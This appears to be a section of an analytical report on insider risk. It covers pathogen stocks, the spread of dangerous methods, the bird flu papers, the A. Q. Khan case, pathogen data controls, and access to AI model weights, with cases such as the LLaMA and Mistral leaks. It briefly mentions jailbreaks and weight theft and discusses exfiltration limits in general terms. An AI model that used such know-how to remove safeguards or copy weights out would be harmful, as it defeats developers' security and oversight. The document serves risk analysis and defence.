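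Smaller reductions in N can also lower risk as much as screening does. Suppose ten similar laboratories have forty people each. Closing three of them would reduce the expected number of self-motivated misuses by 30%, the same as a screening programme that prevented 30% of these misuses across all ten. The effect of closing laboratories is easier to predict, provided the staff don't move to the other seven. But closure also ends any useful research the three were doing.

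Limiting the number of institutions does not limit how many people have access, so the risk can still grow if the two laboratories give access to more staff. But having few sites makes it easier to count those people and supervise them closely.

The limit also applies only to known stocks. In July 2014, workers preparing to move a laboratory found six sealed vials of smallpox virus in a cardboard box from 1954, in a cold room at the National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, Maryland. Tests showed that two of the vials still contained live virus. Smallpox virus had therefore been stored for decades in at least one place besides the two official sites. Theft was probably unlikely while the vials were forgotten, but someone who came across them could have taken one without leaving a gap in any inventory. CDC has since proposed fuller reporting when unregistered facilities discover select agents,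 according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*.

Keeping the existing smallpox samples at two sites also does not prevent a laboratory with the sequence, equipment and skill from trying to make the virus again. Scientists have already reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and the government added it to the select agent list in 2005. The smallpox virus has a much larger genome and would be harder to build.

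A two-site rule would achieve less for most other select agents because they still occur in nature, and a trained microbiologist can isolate many of them from soil or infected animals. But the National Academies noted that some laboratories keep purified strains of the most dangerous pathogens and that their staff may know how to grow them. Limiting the number of laboratories would make those strains harder to obtain.

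### What the controls cost research

*The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) reports that medical and behavioural screening for BSL-4 laboratories generally took one to two months or longer. Background investigations took from three months to two years, depending on the clearance and the institution. New staff then needed extensive supervised training before they could work alone, although most of this training was for safety and would be necessary even without an insider threat.

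In a survey of select agent researchers in 2004 and 2005, more than 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, according to Morse. About 40% said they had spent research money on security improvements. Even so, 93.4% of respondents to a later survey agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules. Nearly all of these respondents had passed the check, and their opinion of it does not measure how much misuse it prevents.

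Morse summarises the most direct attempt to measure how much the controls hinder research, a 2010 study by Dias and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. For comparison, they also counted papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in funding per paper |
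|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Funding per paper also rose for *Klebsiella*, the unregulated bacterium, so the new laws cannot explain the whole increase. Dividing by the change for *Klebsiella* leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Morse objects that even this may have other causes, such as the price of laboratory animals, the cost of high-containment work and a change in the kind of research. These objections are reasonable, though Morse helped to design the original rules. The cause is particularly hard to isolate because biodefence funding surged after the anthrax letters, at the same time as the regulations were introduced.

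Slower research can also raise the expected harm from misuse. With 230 similar institutions, adding one more increases the expected number of misuses by about 0.4%. If the new institution's work led to a vaccine or treatment that reduced the average damage by more than that, the expected harm would fall. A rule that delays the vaccine keeps D higher for longer, which could outweigh a small reduction in q. The argument is much weaker for a laboratory whose research has no realistic prospect of reducing the damage.

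The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose after the laws took effect, and Dias and colleagues found that new scientists entered the field, although many did not stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. The work also spread to more institutions. The laws may have changed the risk from each person, but they did not stop the number of holders from growing while the government funded more research.

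## Why shared knowledge is harder to contain than shared material

Controls on select agents mostly protect vials, freezers and rooms, and do much less to protect knowledge. An inventory check might reveal a missing vial, but it won't reveal a copied file, because the original is still in its folder, or a method that someone has memorized. Staff also keep what they know when they leave, and nobody can make a method secret again once it is public.

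More people could misuse shared knowledge than shared material, because former staff can retain what they learned after they lose access to the laboratory. Someone who retired ten years ago can no longer open the freezer where samples are stored but may still remember the method.

### How the chance of a leak builds up

Suppose that each person who knows a secret leaks it at an average rate of λ times a year, that the rate never changes, and that people act independently. If n people know the secret for t years, the expected number of leaks is λnt, and:

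chance of at least one leak = 1 − exp(−λnt)

The term exp(−λnt) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −λnt. It gives the chance that nobody leaks.

At a rate of one leak per 10,000 person-years, a secret known to 100 people has a 4.9% chance of leaking at least once over five years, and a secret known to 1,000 people has a 39% chance. Adding a laboratory with 40 staff raises the five-year chance by 1.9 percentage points if 100 people already know the secret, and by 1.2 points if 1,000 do. The expected number of leaks rises by 0.02 in both cases.

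If the number of people changes, nt becomes the total number of person-years for which people have known the secret. Staff turnover can raise this total substantially, because people who leave still know the secret. If a laboratory always employs forty people and replaces ten of them each year, ninety people will know its methods after five years.

| Time since the laboratory opened | Person-years of access to the freezer | Person-years of knowing the method | Chance of a theft from the freezer | Chance of a leak of the method |
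|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 200 | 325 | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 20 years | 800 | 2,800 | 7.7% | 24% |

The table uses the same rate of 0.0001 for theft and for leaks, so the whole difference comes from former staff. If the laboratory closed after five years and destroyed its cultures, the risk of theft would end, but there would still be a 0.9% chance that one of the ninety people who knew the method would leak it in the following year. That is more than twice the 0.4% annual risk from the original forty.

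The assumption that former staff leak at the same rate as current staff could overstate or understate the risk. Former staff forget details and their methods go out of date, but they also no longer work with supervisors and colleagues who might notice a change in their behaviour.

### An attempt to measure the rate

The best-known estimate of λ comes from a study of conspiracy theories, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which estimated how long thousands of people could have hidden a faked Moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure. To get a realistic value for λ, Grimes used three real secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the rate per person from that.

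| Secret | People involved, according to Grimes | Years until exposure | Leaks per million person-years | Five-year chance of a leak among 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 2.0% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 2.1% |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 | 71% |

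The last column shows the results of applying the formula above to his rates. The rate of 0.0001 used earlier, or 100 per million, lies between his highest and lowest. His two lowest rates are close to the 3.3 attacks per million person-years suggested by the anthrax letters, but this is a coincidence, because his rates measure disclosures rather than attacks.

The paper contained a mathematical error. To allow for conspirators dying, Grimes multiplied the current leak rate by all the time that had passed, as if the group had always been its current size. In his example of 5,000 people whose number halves every ten years, the chance that the secret had come out rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Three days after publication, nmrqip (2016) pointed this out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical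 flaw in the methods section*. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk year by year. In the example, the chance then reaches about 20% after 14 years and levels off near 30%.

Grimes correctly maintained that his conclusions stood, because his main results assumed a constant number of people. The correction also left his estimates of λ unchanged. He later used the repaired equation for growing groups in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), which considers an imagined COVID-19 hoax. He estimated a 50% chance that about 53,000 public-health staff would expose the hoax within 171 weeks. Adding the growing number of researchers who published on the disease shortened the time to 50 weeks.

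The estimates of λ have larger problems than the equation did. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that Grimes had only three cases and had guessed the number of people in each. For the NSA, Grimes counted the entire workforce, although perhaps only tens or hundreds of people knew about the programme. With 300 people instead of 30,000, the rate would be about 409 per million instead of 4. Grimes had deliberately chosen high headcounts to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

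A second bias works in the other direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that λ looks too high because a sample of exposed secrets leaves out every secret that people have kept. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Other NSA insiders had described the agency's surveillance before Edward Snowden did in 2013, but he brought proof. The Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals before the study was exposed.

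This last objection matters less for a dangerous method, because a leak can do harm without convincing the public. It only has to reach one capable buyer, who can test the method by trying it. But Grimes's cases are also a poor guide to laboratories because the people who exposed them were reporting what they saw as wrongdoing, and a scientist who knows a legitimate but dangerous method usually has no scandal to report. Somebody who sold the method to a foreign government would try to hide the sale, so it might never appear in the data. Grimes also counted accidental leaks, which are not insider misuse. His rates illustrate how quickly risk grows with the number of people who know a secret, but they are not a sound basis for predicting when a particular secret will get out.

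### When the most optimistic person decides

Some people disclose dangerous knowledge because they think doing so will help. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could set off a chain reaction and make a very powerful bomb possible. He decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on such a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to the British atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

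Rotblat assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments and could have released the same information. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this story to illustrate a general problem: when any one of several people can act alone, the person with the most favourable view of the action decides for everyone. The others may all judge that disclosure would be a mistake, but their restraint can't keep the information secret once one person has released it.

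In their model, N people each estimate the value of disclosing something. The true value is V, which is negative if disclosure does more harm than good. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and a person discloses if the estimate comes out above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, one person correctly holds back with probability F(−V), and:

chance that somebody discloses = 1 − F(−V)^N

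This has the same form as the formula for aggregate risk, but each person's chance of failure can be far higher than any plausible rate of malice. Suppose the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve, and the harm from disclosure equals one standard deviation, a measure of the typical error. Each person then has a 15.9% chance of wrongly deciding to disclose. If the harm is three times as large, the chance is 0.13%.

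| People who can disclose alone | Chance of disclosure when the harm is hard to judge | Chance of disclosure when the harm is three times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.54% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 1.3% |
| 230 | Practically 100% | 27% |

The curse is therefore strongest for findings whose danger is open to dispute, which probably includes much controversial research. Few competent virologists would misjudge the danger of a complete recipe for a weapon, but they could reasonably disagree about an experiment that might also help with vaccines. The figures assume that scientists err independently. Scientists who trained together and read the same risk assessment will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one of them discloses the finding.

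Voting would remove most of the problem in this model. If five people disclosed only when a majority favoured it, the chance of a harmful disclosure in the harder case would fall from 57.8% to 3.1%. People who cannot consult each other can still demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, each of four people able to disclose should do so only if the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation. But explaining a dangerous finding to the other people who must vote on it may spread it further.

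Bostrom and his co-authors also consider whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. They reply that people may more readily remember disclosures that turned out well, and that a fair vote might include people without access. A further reply, which applies to dangerous methods, is that people can later publish a method they wrongly kept secret but cannot take back one they wrongly published. Still, a rule against disclosure can protect a careless laboratory from exposure, so it needs an exception for reporting unsafe work to the authorities.

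A well-meaning disclosure is insider misuse only if it breaks the terms of access. An institution that is free to publish a finding breaks no such terms by publishing it, even if the decision is a terrible one. An employee who leaks the same finding against those terms has committed insider misuse, whatever the motive. Vetting does little to prevent either kind of disclosure, because records checks and suitability interviews look for criminals, spies and troubled people, and an honest optimist will pass. The number of independent decision-makers can also differ. An eleventh institution with forty employees would add one decision-maker if every institution required a committee's approval and all staff obeyed, but forty if any employee might act alone.

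### The bird flu papers

In 2011 reviewers tried to share a dangerous finding with only some scientists. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had independently made viruses derived from H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. Fouchier had submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

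The US government, which had helped fund both projects, asked NSABB for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The government would find a way to give the full versions to people with a legitimate need, such as health officials watching for similar changes in wild viruses.

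No scheme to limit the full flu papers to approved readers ever operated. At a WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2012, flu specialists and officials concluded that nobody could set one up quickly enough. It was unclear who would hold the papers, who would qualify to read them, and who would settle disputes. Many of the people with the best claim to read them worked in countries where the virus was circulating, so a purely American scheme would have been of limited use. US export rules exempt openly published research, but a partly secret paper could lose that exemption. US freedom of information law could also make it hard for the government to withhold unclassified papers it held.

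In March 2012 NSABB considered revised versions of both papers, along with new information about their risks and benefits. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the methods included. Fouchier needed an export licence from the Dutch government to send his revised paper to the journal.

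A restricted scheme might well have leaked. With 1,000 approved readers and an annual leak rate of 0.0001 per reader, the chance of a leak over five years would have been 39%. But full publication made disclosure certain and immediate, so even a leaky scheme could have gained time for work on vaccines. Restricting access would also have slowed the scientists who were meant to benefit. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall said that sharing research only with legitimate users was ideal but extremely difficult in practice. She attributed gaps in knowledge about the H5N1 virus now circulating in birds and cows partly to the obstacles researchers had faced.

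The attempt also came late. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, three months before the board made its recommendation. Preprints, which scientists post online before journal review, have since left even less time to intervene. *Open sharing of biotechnology research* (2022) summarises an argument by James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink of Oxford University that oversight should therefore begin earlier in a project. RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposes reviews before, during and after each of the organisation's own biosecurity research projects, with limits on releasing methods or data when the risk is high. Such reviews can reduce the number of people who learn a dangerous detail, which is more reliable than asking them to keep it secret afterwards.

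### Khan and the subcontractor

The most damaging known leak of nuclear technology began at a commercial subcontractor. In the early 1970s Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco, a consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the centrifuges that do this for reactor fuel can also produce material for bombs. Urenco's Dutch partner gave some of its specialist engineering work to FDO, a research laboratory in Amsterdam.

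In 1972 FDO hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe and spoke Dutch and German. He was cleared only for less sensitive work, but he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, and in 1974 he helped translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge. After India tested a nuclear device that May, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and reported him. FDO moved Khan to other duties in 1975, and that December he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers.

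After A. Q. Khan took knowledge of Urenco's centrifuges to Pakistan, Urenco still had all its centrifuges and drawings, so an inventory would have found nothing missing. Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium by the 1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served the summons. By then, punishing Khan could not have recovered the knowledge.

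Khan seems to have approached Pakistan himself, so he began as a self-motivated insider and then gained the support of a state. He worked for FDO, a subcontractor, so counting only Urenco's own employees would have understated how many people had access. FDO had formal limits on what Khan could see, but its managers let him see more because he was useful. A subcontractor's habits therefore matter as much as the consortium's rules, although one case cannot show how much risk an average subcontractor adds.

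### Skills that people cannot write down

The strongest objection to these arguments is that written knowledge is often useless to people without practical skill, which scientists call tacit knowledge. It includes judging by eye whether a culture is healthy, or knowing which step in a procedure usually goes wrong. People acquire it through practice, generally beside someone who already has it.

Kathleen Vogel found that even well-equipped laboratories sometimes struggled to repeat published experiments because the written instructions left so much out. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared several state and terrorist programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and concluded that a lack of expertise, teamwork and stable management had limited them more than a lack of access to information. The Soviet Union had to move experienced staff as well as documents when it transferred anthrax production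 to a new site. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in its attempts at biological weapons despite having money and some trained scientists. Libya bought centrifuge parts and designs from Khan's network but was still far from a working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) points out that publication helps an attacker only as far as the attacker can understand and apply the research. This limit can reduce the risk considerably. Suppose 1,000 people know a method and each has a 0.0001 chance per year of leaking it, but only one leak in twenty reaches somebody able to use it. The chance of a usable leak within five years is then 2.5%, compared with 39% if every leak were usable.

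That discount applies to outsiders who receive the information, and much less to insiders. People who have worked with a pathogen for years are the most likely to have the skills that a published paper leaves out. When they leave, they take both the written method and the experience needed to make it work. Khan was valuable to Pakistan because he had worked among centrifuge engineers and knew which suppliers to approach, though he still needed a large organisation and several years. The objection is therefore a good reason to worry less about leaked documents and more about who hires a laboratory's former staff. It also suggests that an institution adds less risk if its staff only read the results than if they learn to do the work.

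The protection may weaken over time. In their online essay *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish cite Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book but argue, without offering measurements, that automated laboratories and cheaper DNA synthesis are making information a greater obstacle than skill. At the 2025 workshop, Gronvall and the immunologist Lynda Stuart stressed how much scientists still did not know about designing viruses and how much laboratory testing this required. But a leak is permanent, so its risk depends on how many people will be able to use the information in twenty years as well as how many can today. The published smallpox genome, for instance, became much more dangerous once companies could synthesise long stretches of DNA to order.

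### Sorting pathogen data by risk

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying an earlier idea, giving details only to approved users, to data that could train biological AI models. It sorts the data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from them. These levels do not correspond to the biosafety levels for laboratories, despite the similar name.

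| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants | Managed access, with logs of use and limits on downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect new species, survive in the environment and escape detection | Proof of identity, including hardware keys |
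| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity and resist treatment | Approval of the intended use, with work in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential human pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening of users in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

At the top two levels, researchers would use a trusted research environment, where they send their code to the data and only results that pass a check can leave. The environment would also block the export of models trained on the most hazardous data, since an insider could otherwise take out much of what the model had learned from that data. Health researchers in England and the United States already use similar systems for patient records, but not for training large AI models.

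This approach suits large datasets better than it would have suited the bird flu papers. A virologist can remember a paper's main findings, but an insider who wants millions of measurements has to copy them, which gives the operator a chance to notice. One proposed warning sign is a burst of downloads in the week before someone leaves a job. The data are therefore easier to contain than most knowledge, provided they stay inside the environment. At the lower levels, where users can take copies away, logs and watermarks may help trace a leak but cannot undo it.

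The proposal covers only newly created data. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security organisation, says attempts to redact data that are already public are "unlikely to work". She argues that scientists have not yet generated most of the data that future models will need, so controls can still make a difference.

There is promising but early evidence that a model's abilities depend on particular data. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Its predictions improved when another team trained it further on such viruses. Withholding data can therefore limit a model, but only while others cannot obtain a substitute. Stuart warned that a malicious user could retrain a model on a different dataset. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that some models can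 already predict, from genetic sequences alone, how well viruses will grow and spread, and that they would need to revise their levels if this became common.

Under the proposal, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write detailed rules that bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants. Scientists would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, and the restrictions would lapse for any pathogen causing a major outbreak. These provisions settle some of the questions that defeated the bird flu scheme, such as who decides and how quickly. However, a country with looser rules could still release similar data to everyone.

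The proposal, like the select agent rules, sets no limit on how many institutions can have access. A trusted research environment would approve both institutions and individual researchers, and each would sign a data use agreement. The controls aim to make each user less likely to leak something and to limit how much a user can take. If the number of approved users grew from 100 to 1,000, the controls would have to cut each person's leak rate by 90% to keep the total risk the same.

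## Model weights and research methods: who holds them and what each holder adds

Model weights are easier to contain than most knowledge because nobody can memorise them. An insider who wants them has to copy a very large file, and the developer can restrict who does so. The research methods that produced the model are ordinary knowledge, which spreads whenever researchers talk or change jobs. An institution that starts working with an AI developer may gain the weights, the methods, both or neither.

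### Who can reach a closed model

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. The developer may not be the only holder, because serving millions of customers usually takes rented data centres, and testing often involves outsiders.

| Group | Most access that is publicly known |
|---|---|
| The developer's staff | A copy for the few who can get access to the weights, and permission to run the model for many others |
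| Cloud hosts | Copies on their machines, though perhaps no way for their staff to read them |
| Chip suppliers and data-centre contractors | Physical proximity to the machines |
| Contractors who rate a model's answers | Permission to run the model, in one case with some safeguards off |
| Government testers | Permission to run the model, including before release |
| Outside evaluators embedded at a developer | Probably permission to run the model |

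Being able to run a model can be dangerous even without a copy of its weights, especially inside the company that made it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that staff use the most capable models first. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launching it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Some staff also use versions without the usual safety filters. An employee with no access to the weights may therefore get more dangerous help from a model than any customer can.

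Contractors can have similar access in much larger numbers. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those classifiers did not cover the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people used the platforms, more than five times the number of people approved for select agents in the United States. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it plans for. The platforms did not give contractors a copy of the model, so Anthropic could close the gap after noticing it.

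Government testers also need only permission to run a model. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

Embedded evaluators are the newest group. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. The evaluators would be insiders too, but unlike an eleventh laboratory they might also reduce the risk from existing staff, because they could notice misuse that managers had missed or preferred to ignore. They would have little need for a copy of the weights to do this. If one organisation supplied evaluators to several developers,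 it would also be a shared contractor, with the common-cause risk that Irregular's faulty tests illustrated.

### RAND's five security levels

Much current thinking about who should have access to model weights goes back to RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and described a security level for each. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 should stop professionals looking for an easy target, and Level 3 should stop organised criminals and insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and Level 5 is meant to withstand the operations those states care about most.

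Several of RAND's recommendations correspond to terms in the formula for expected harm. It advised companies to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, which limits where a theft could occur. It also recommended authorising fewer people, which lowers m, and running insider-threat programmes, which should lower q. It favoured tools that let staff use a model without being able to read the whole weights file. But the study covered only the copying of weights, so a company could reach Level 5 and still have thousands of contractors misusing a model they were allowed to query.

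Anthropic has adopted much of this approach. In October 2024 it published plans to end permanent access to the weights and to require a stated reason and approval by more than one person for temporary access. It also planned an insider-threat programme and fake weights to expose intruders. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) controls that the company put into effect when it released Claude Opus 4, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

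The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends stronger security than Anthropic commits to. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or take over the work of whole teams of AI researchers, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". In the second case, it also recommends controls strong enough to restrain malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. For the most dangerous biological uses, the company plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

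Delaney and colleagues note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to describe how they manage risks from the internal use of their models but set no minimum standard. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to protect against insider threats. Delaney and colleagues want companies to go further and tell regulators, in confidence, how many people have each level of access and how the company vets them. With those numbers, a regulator could begin to estimate how much another partner would add to the risk, whereas at present it would have to guess both m and q.

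### Are a cloud host's staff insiders?

That headcount can be unclear, as a public argument in November 2025 showed. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic promised that ASL-3 would leave it highly protected against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams". The promise excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The policy did not make clear whether an insider had to work for Anthropic.

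Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that the company was probably breaking its security commitments. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Anthropic's Claude models to their customers, so he reasoned that copies of the weights must sit in many of their data centres. A team backed by a senior executive at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and computers are very hard to defend against someone who has such access. Habryka inferred where the weights were from where the service was available, and did not claim that anyone had tried to take them.

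Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy head of information security, wrote that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment, but would not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky argued that the policy did not cover the scenario because people with authorised access at a cloud host were insiders, much as the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses the word. He also doubted that the three companies had teams for stealing from their partners. At that level of capability, he was mainly concerned about terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

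Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, or at most its contractors. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought the estimate was far too high, since few people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He later explained that he had meant only those few. He still counted staff with only physical access to the machines as attackers whom the standard should stop, and his impression was that it did.

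The remaining disagreement was technical. Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware had a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic had itself published a list of improvements that data centres would need. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because a host has good reason to keep secret the details that would settle the question.

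Karnofsky's reading of "insider" is close to the definition used here, which counts a supplier's staff as insiders if their work gives them authorised access. But Habryka was right that the ambiguity mattered. At the illustrative rate of one misuse per 40,000 people a year, the annual risk of misuse is 0.19% with 75 people and 6.1% with 2,500. Calling the extra people insiders and then leaving insiders out of the standard does not lower that risk.

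Habryka's scenario also differs from ordinary insider misuse because the host's own executives would order the theft, so its vetting and supervision would offer no protection. He guessed there was about a 6% chance that at least one of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He also suspected, with little confidence, that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than the other two companies'. If so, adding Microsoft would have raised the risk more than adding a company as secure as the other two, since a deliberate attacker looks for the weakest holder.

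Anthropic has removed the disputed wording from the policy without replacing it with anything clearer. The July 2026 version no longer lists the attackers that the standard covers, and it neither defines "insider" nor mentions cloud hosts. One passage refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", so some insiders are evidently not employees, and another passage counts AI systems as insiders. The policy also proposes that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime should not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Google and Microsoft, which worried Habryka as possible attackers, build AI models as well as hosting other companies' models. If they joined such a regime, the other members would not have to treat them as threats.

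Anthropic's reasons for excluding sophisticated insiders in May 2025 amount to a claim that they add little risk. The company argued that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of talking a model out of its safeguards, than through theft, which relatively few employees were capable of anyway. This argument is persuasive if the thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer, but much weaker if the thief posts them online, where one insider can supply an unlimited number of users.

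### A file compared with a culture

Model weights are in some ways easier to guard than pathogens. A developer can count its authorised copies, and a thief needs most or all of the file, whereas a trace of bacteria is enough to grow more.

The large size of model weights gives defenders an advantage that laboratories lack. Suppose a developer's hardware limits the data leaving the systems that hold a two-terabyte model to one megabyte a second. Copying out the whole model would take 23 days, during which somebody might notice, but a 20-kilobyte note describing how the company trained it would take a fiftieth of a second. Such limits therefore protect weights well but do very little to protect methods. They also protect weights less when the developer sends a full copy to another institution, because the protection of that copy then depends on the institution's own limits.

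Hardware can also protect a copy after it arrives. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it, so the machine's owner should not be able to read it. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists and officials what would do most for AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that could profit from the paper's recommendations. If either technology worked as intended, adding a cloud host would add few people who could take the model. The specialists were describing work that still needs doing, so hosts may not yet offer this protection everywhere.

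Leaked model weights are easier to misuse than most stolen pathogens, because they are a complete, working product and the recipient can remove their safeguards with further training. Someone who receives a stolen culture still has to keep it alive, grow it and find a way to spread it.

### Two models that got out

The best evidence about sharing weights comes from two leaks cited by RAND. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan for anyone to download. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta kept its application process, arguing that the process still balanced openness with responsibility.

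In January 2024 an unfamiliar model that performed almost as well as GPT-4 on some tests appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was one of his company's old models and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The copy was compressed, which suggests that a thief may not need to take as much data as the full model contains. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy to its recipient.

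The Mistral leak was plainly insider misuse, by an employee of a customer that held a copy of the weights. The LLaMA leak probably was too, if an approved researcher posted the weights. Both leaks followed from the developer's decision to give copies to other institutions. Background checks on Mistral's own staff could not have prevented a customer's employee from uploading the file. That employee also seems to have been less like a spy than like the honest optimist of the unilateralist's curse, who acts alone after overestimating the benefits, and that sort of person passes vetting.

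Two cases are too few to estimate a leak rate, and they probably overstate the risk for dangerous models. Meta had offered LLaMA to a wide range of researchers, and Mensch said Mistral had distributed its model "quite openly". The recipients had little reason to think a leak would hurt anybody. Mensch did not demand that Hugging Face take the model down, and jokingly suggested that the poster might credit Mistral. A model that could help make a weapon would presumably go to fewer and more careful people.

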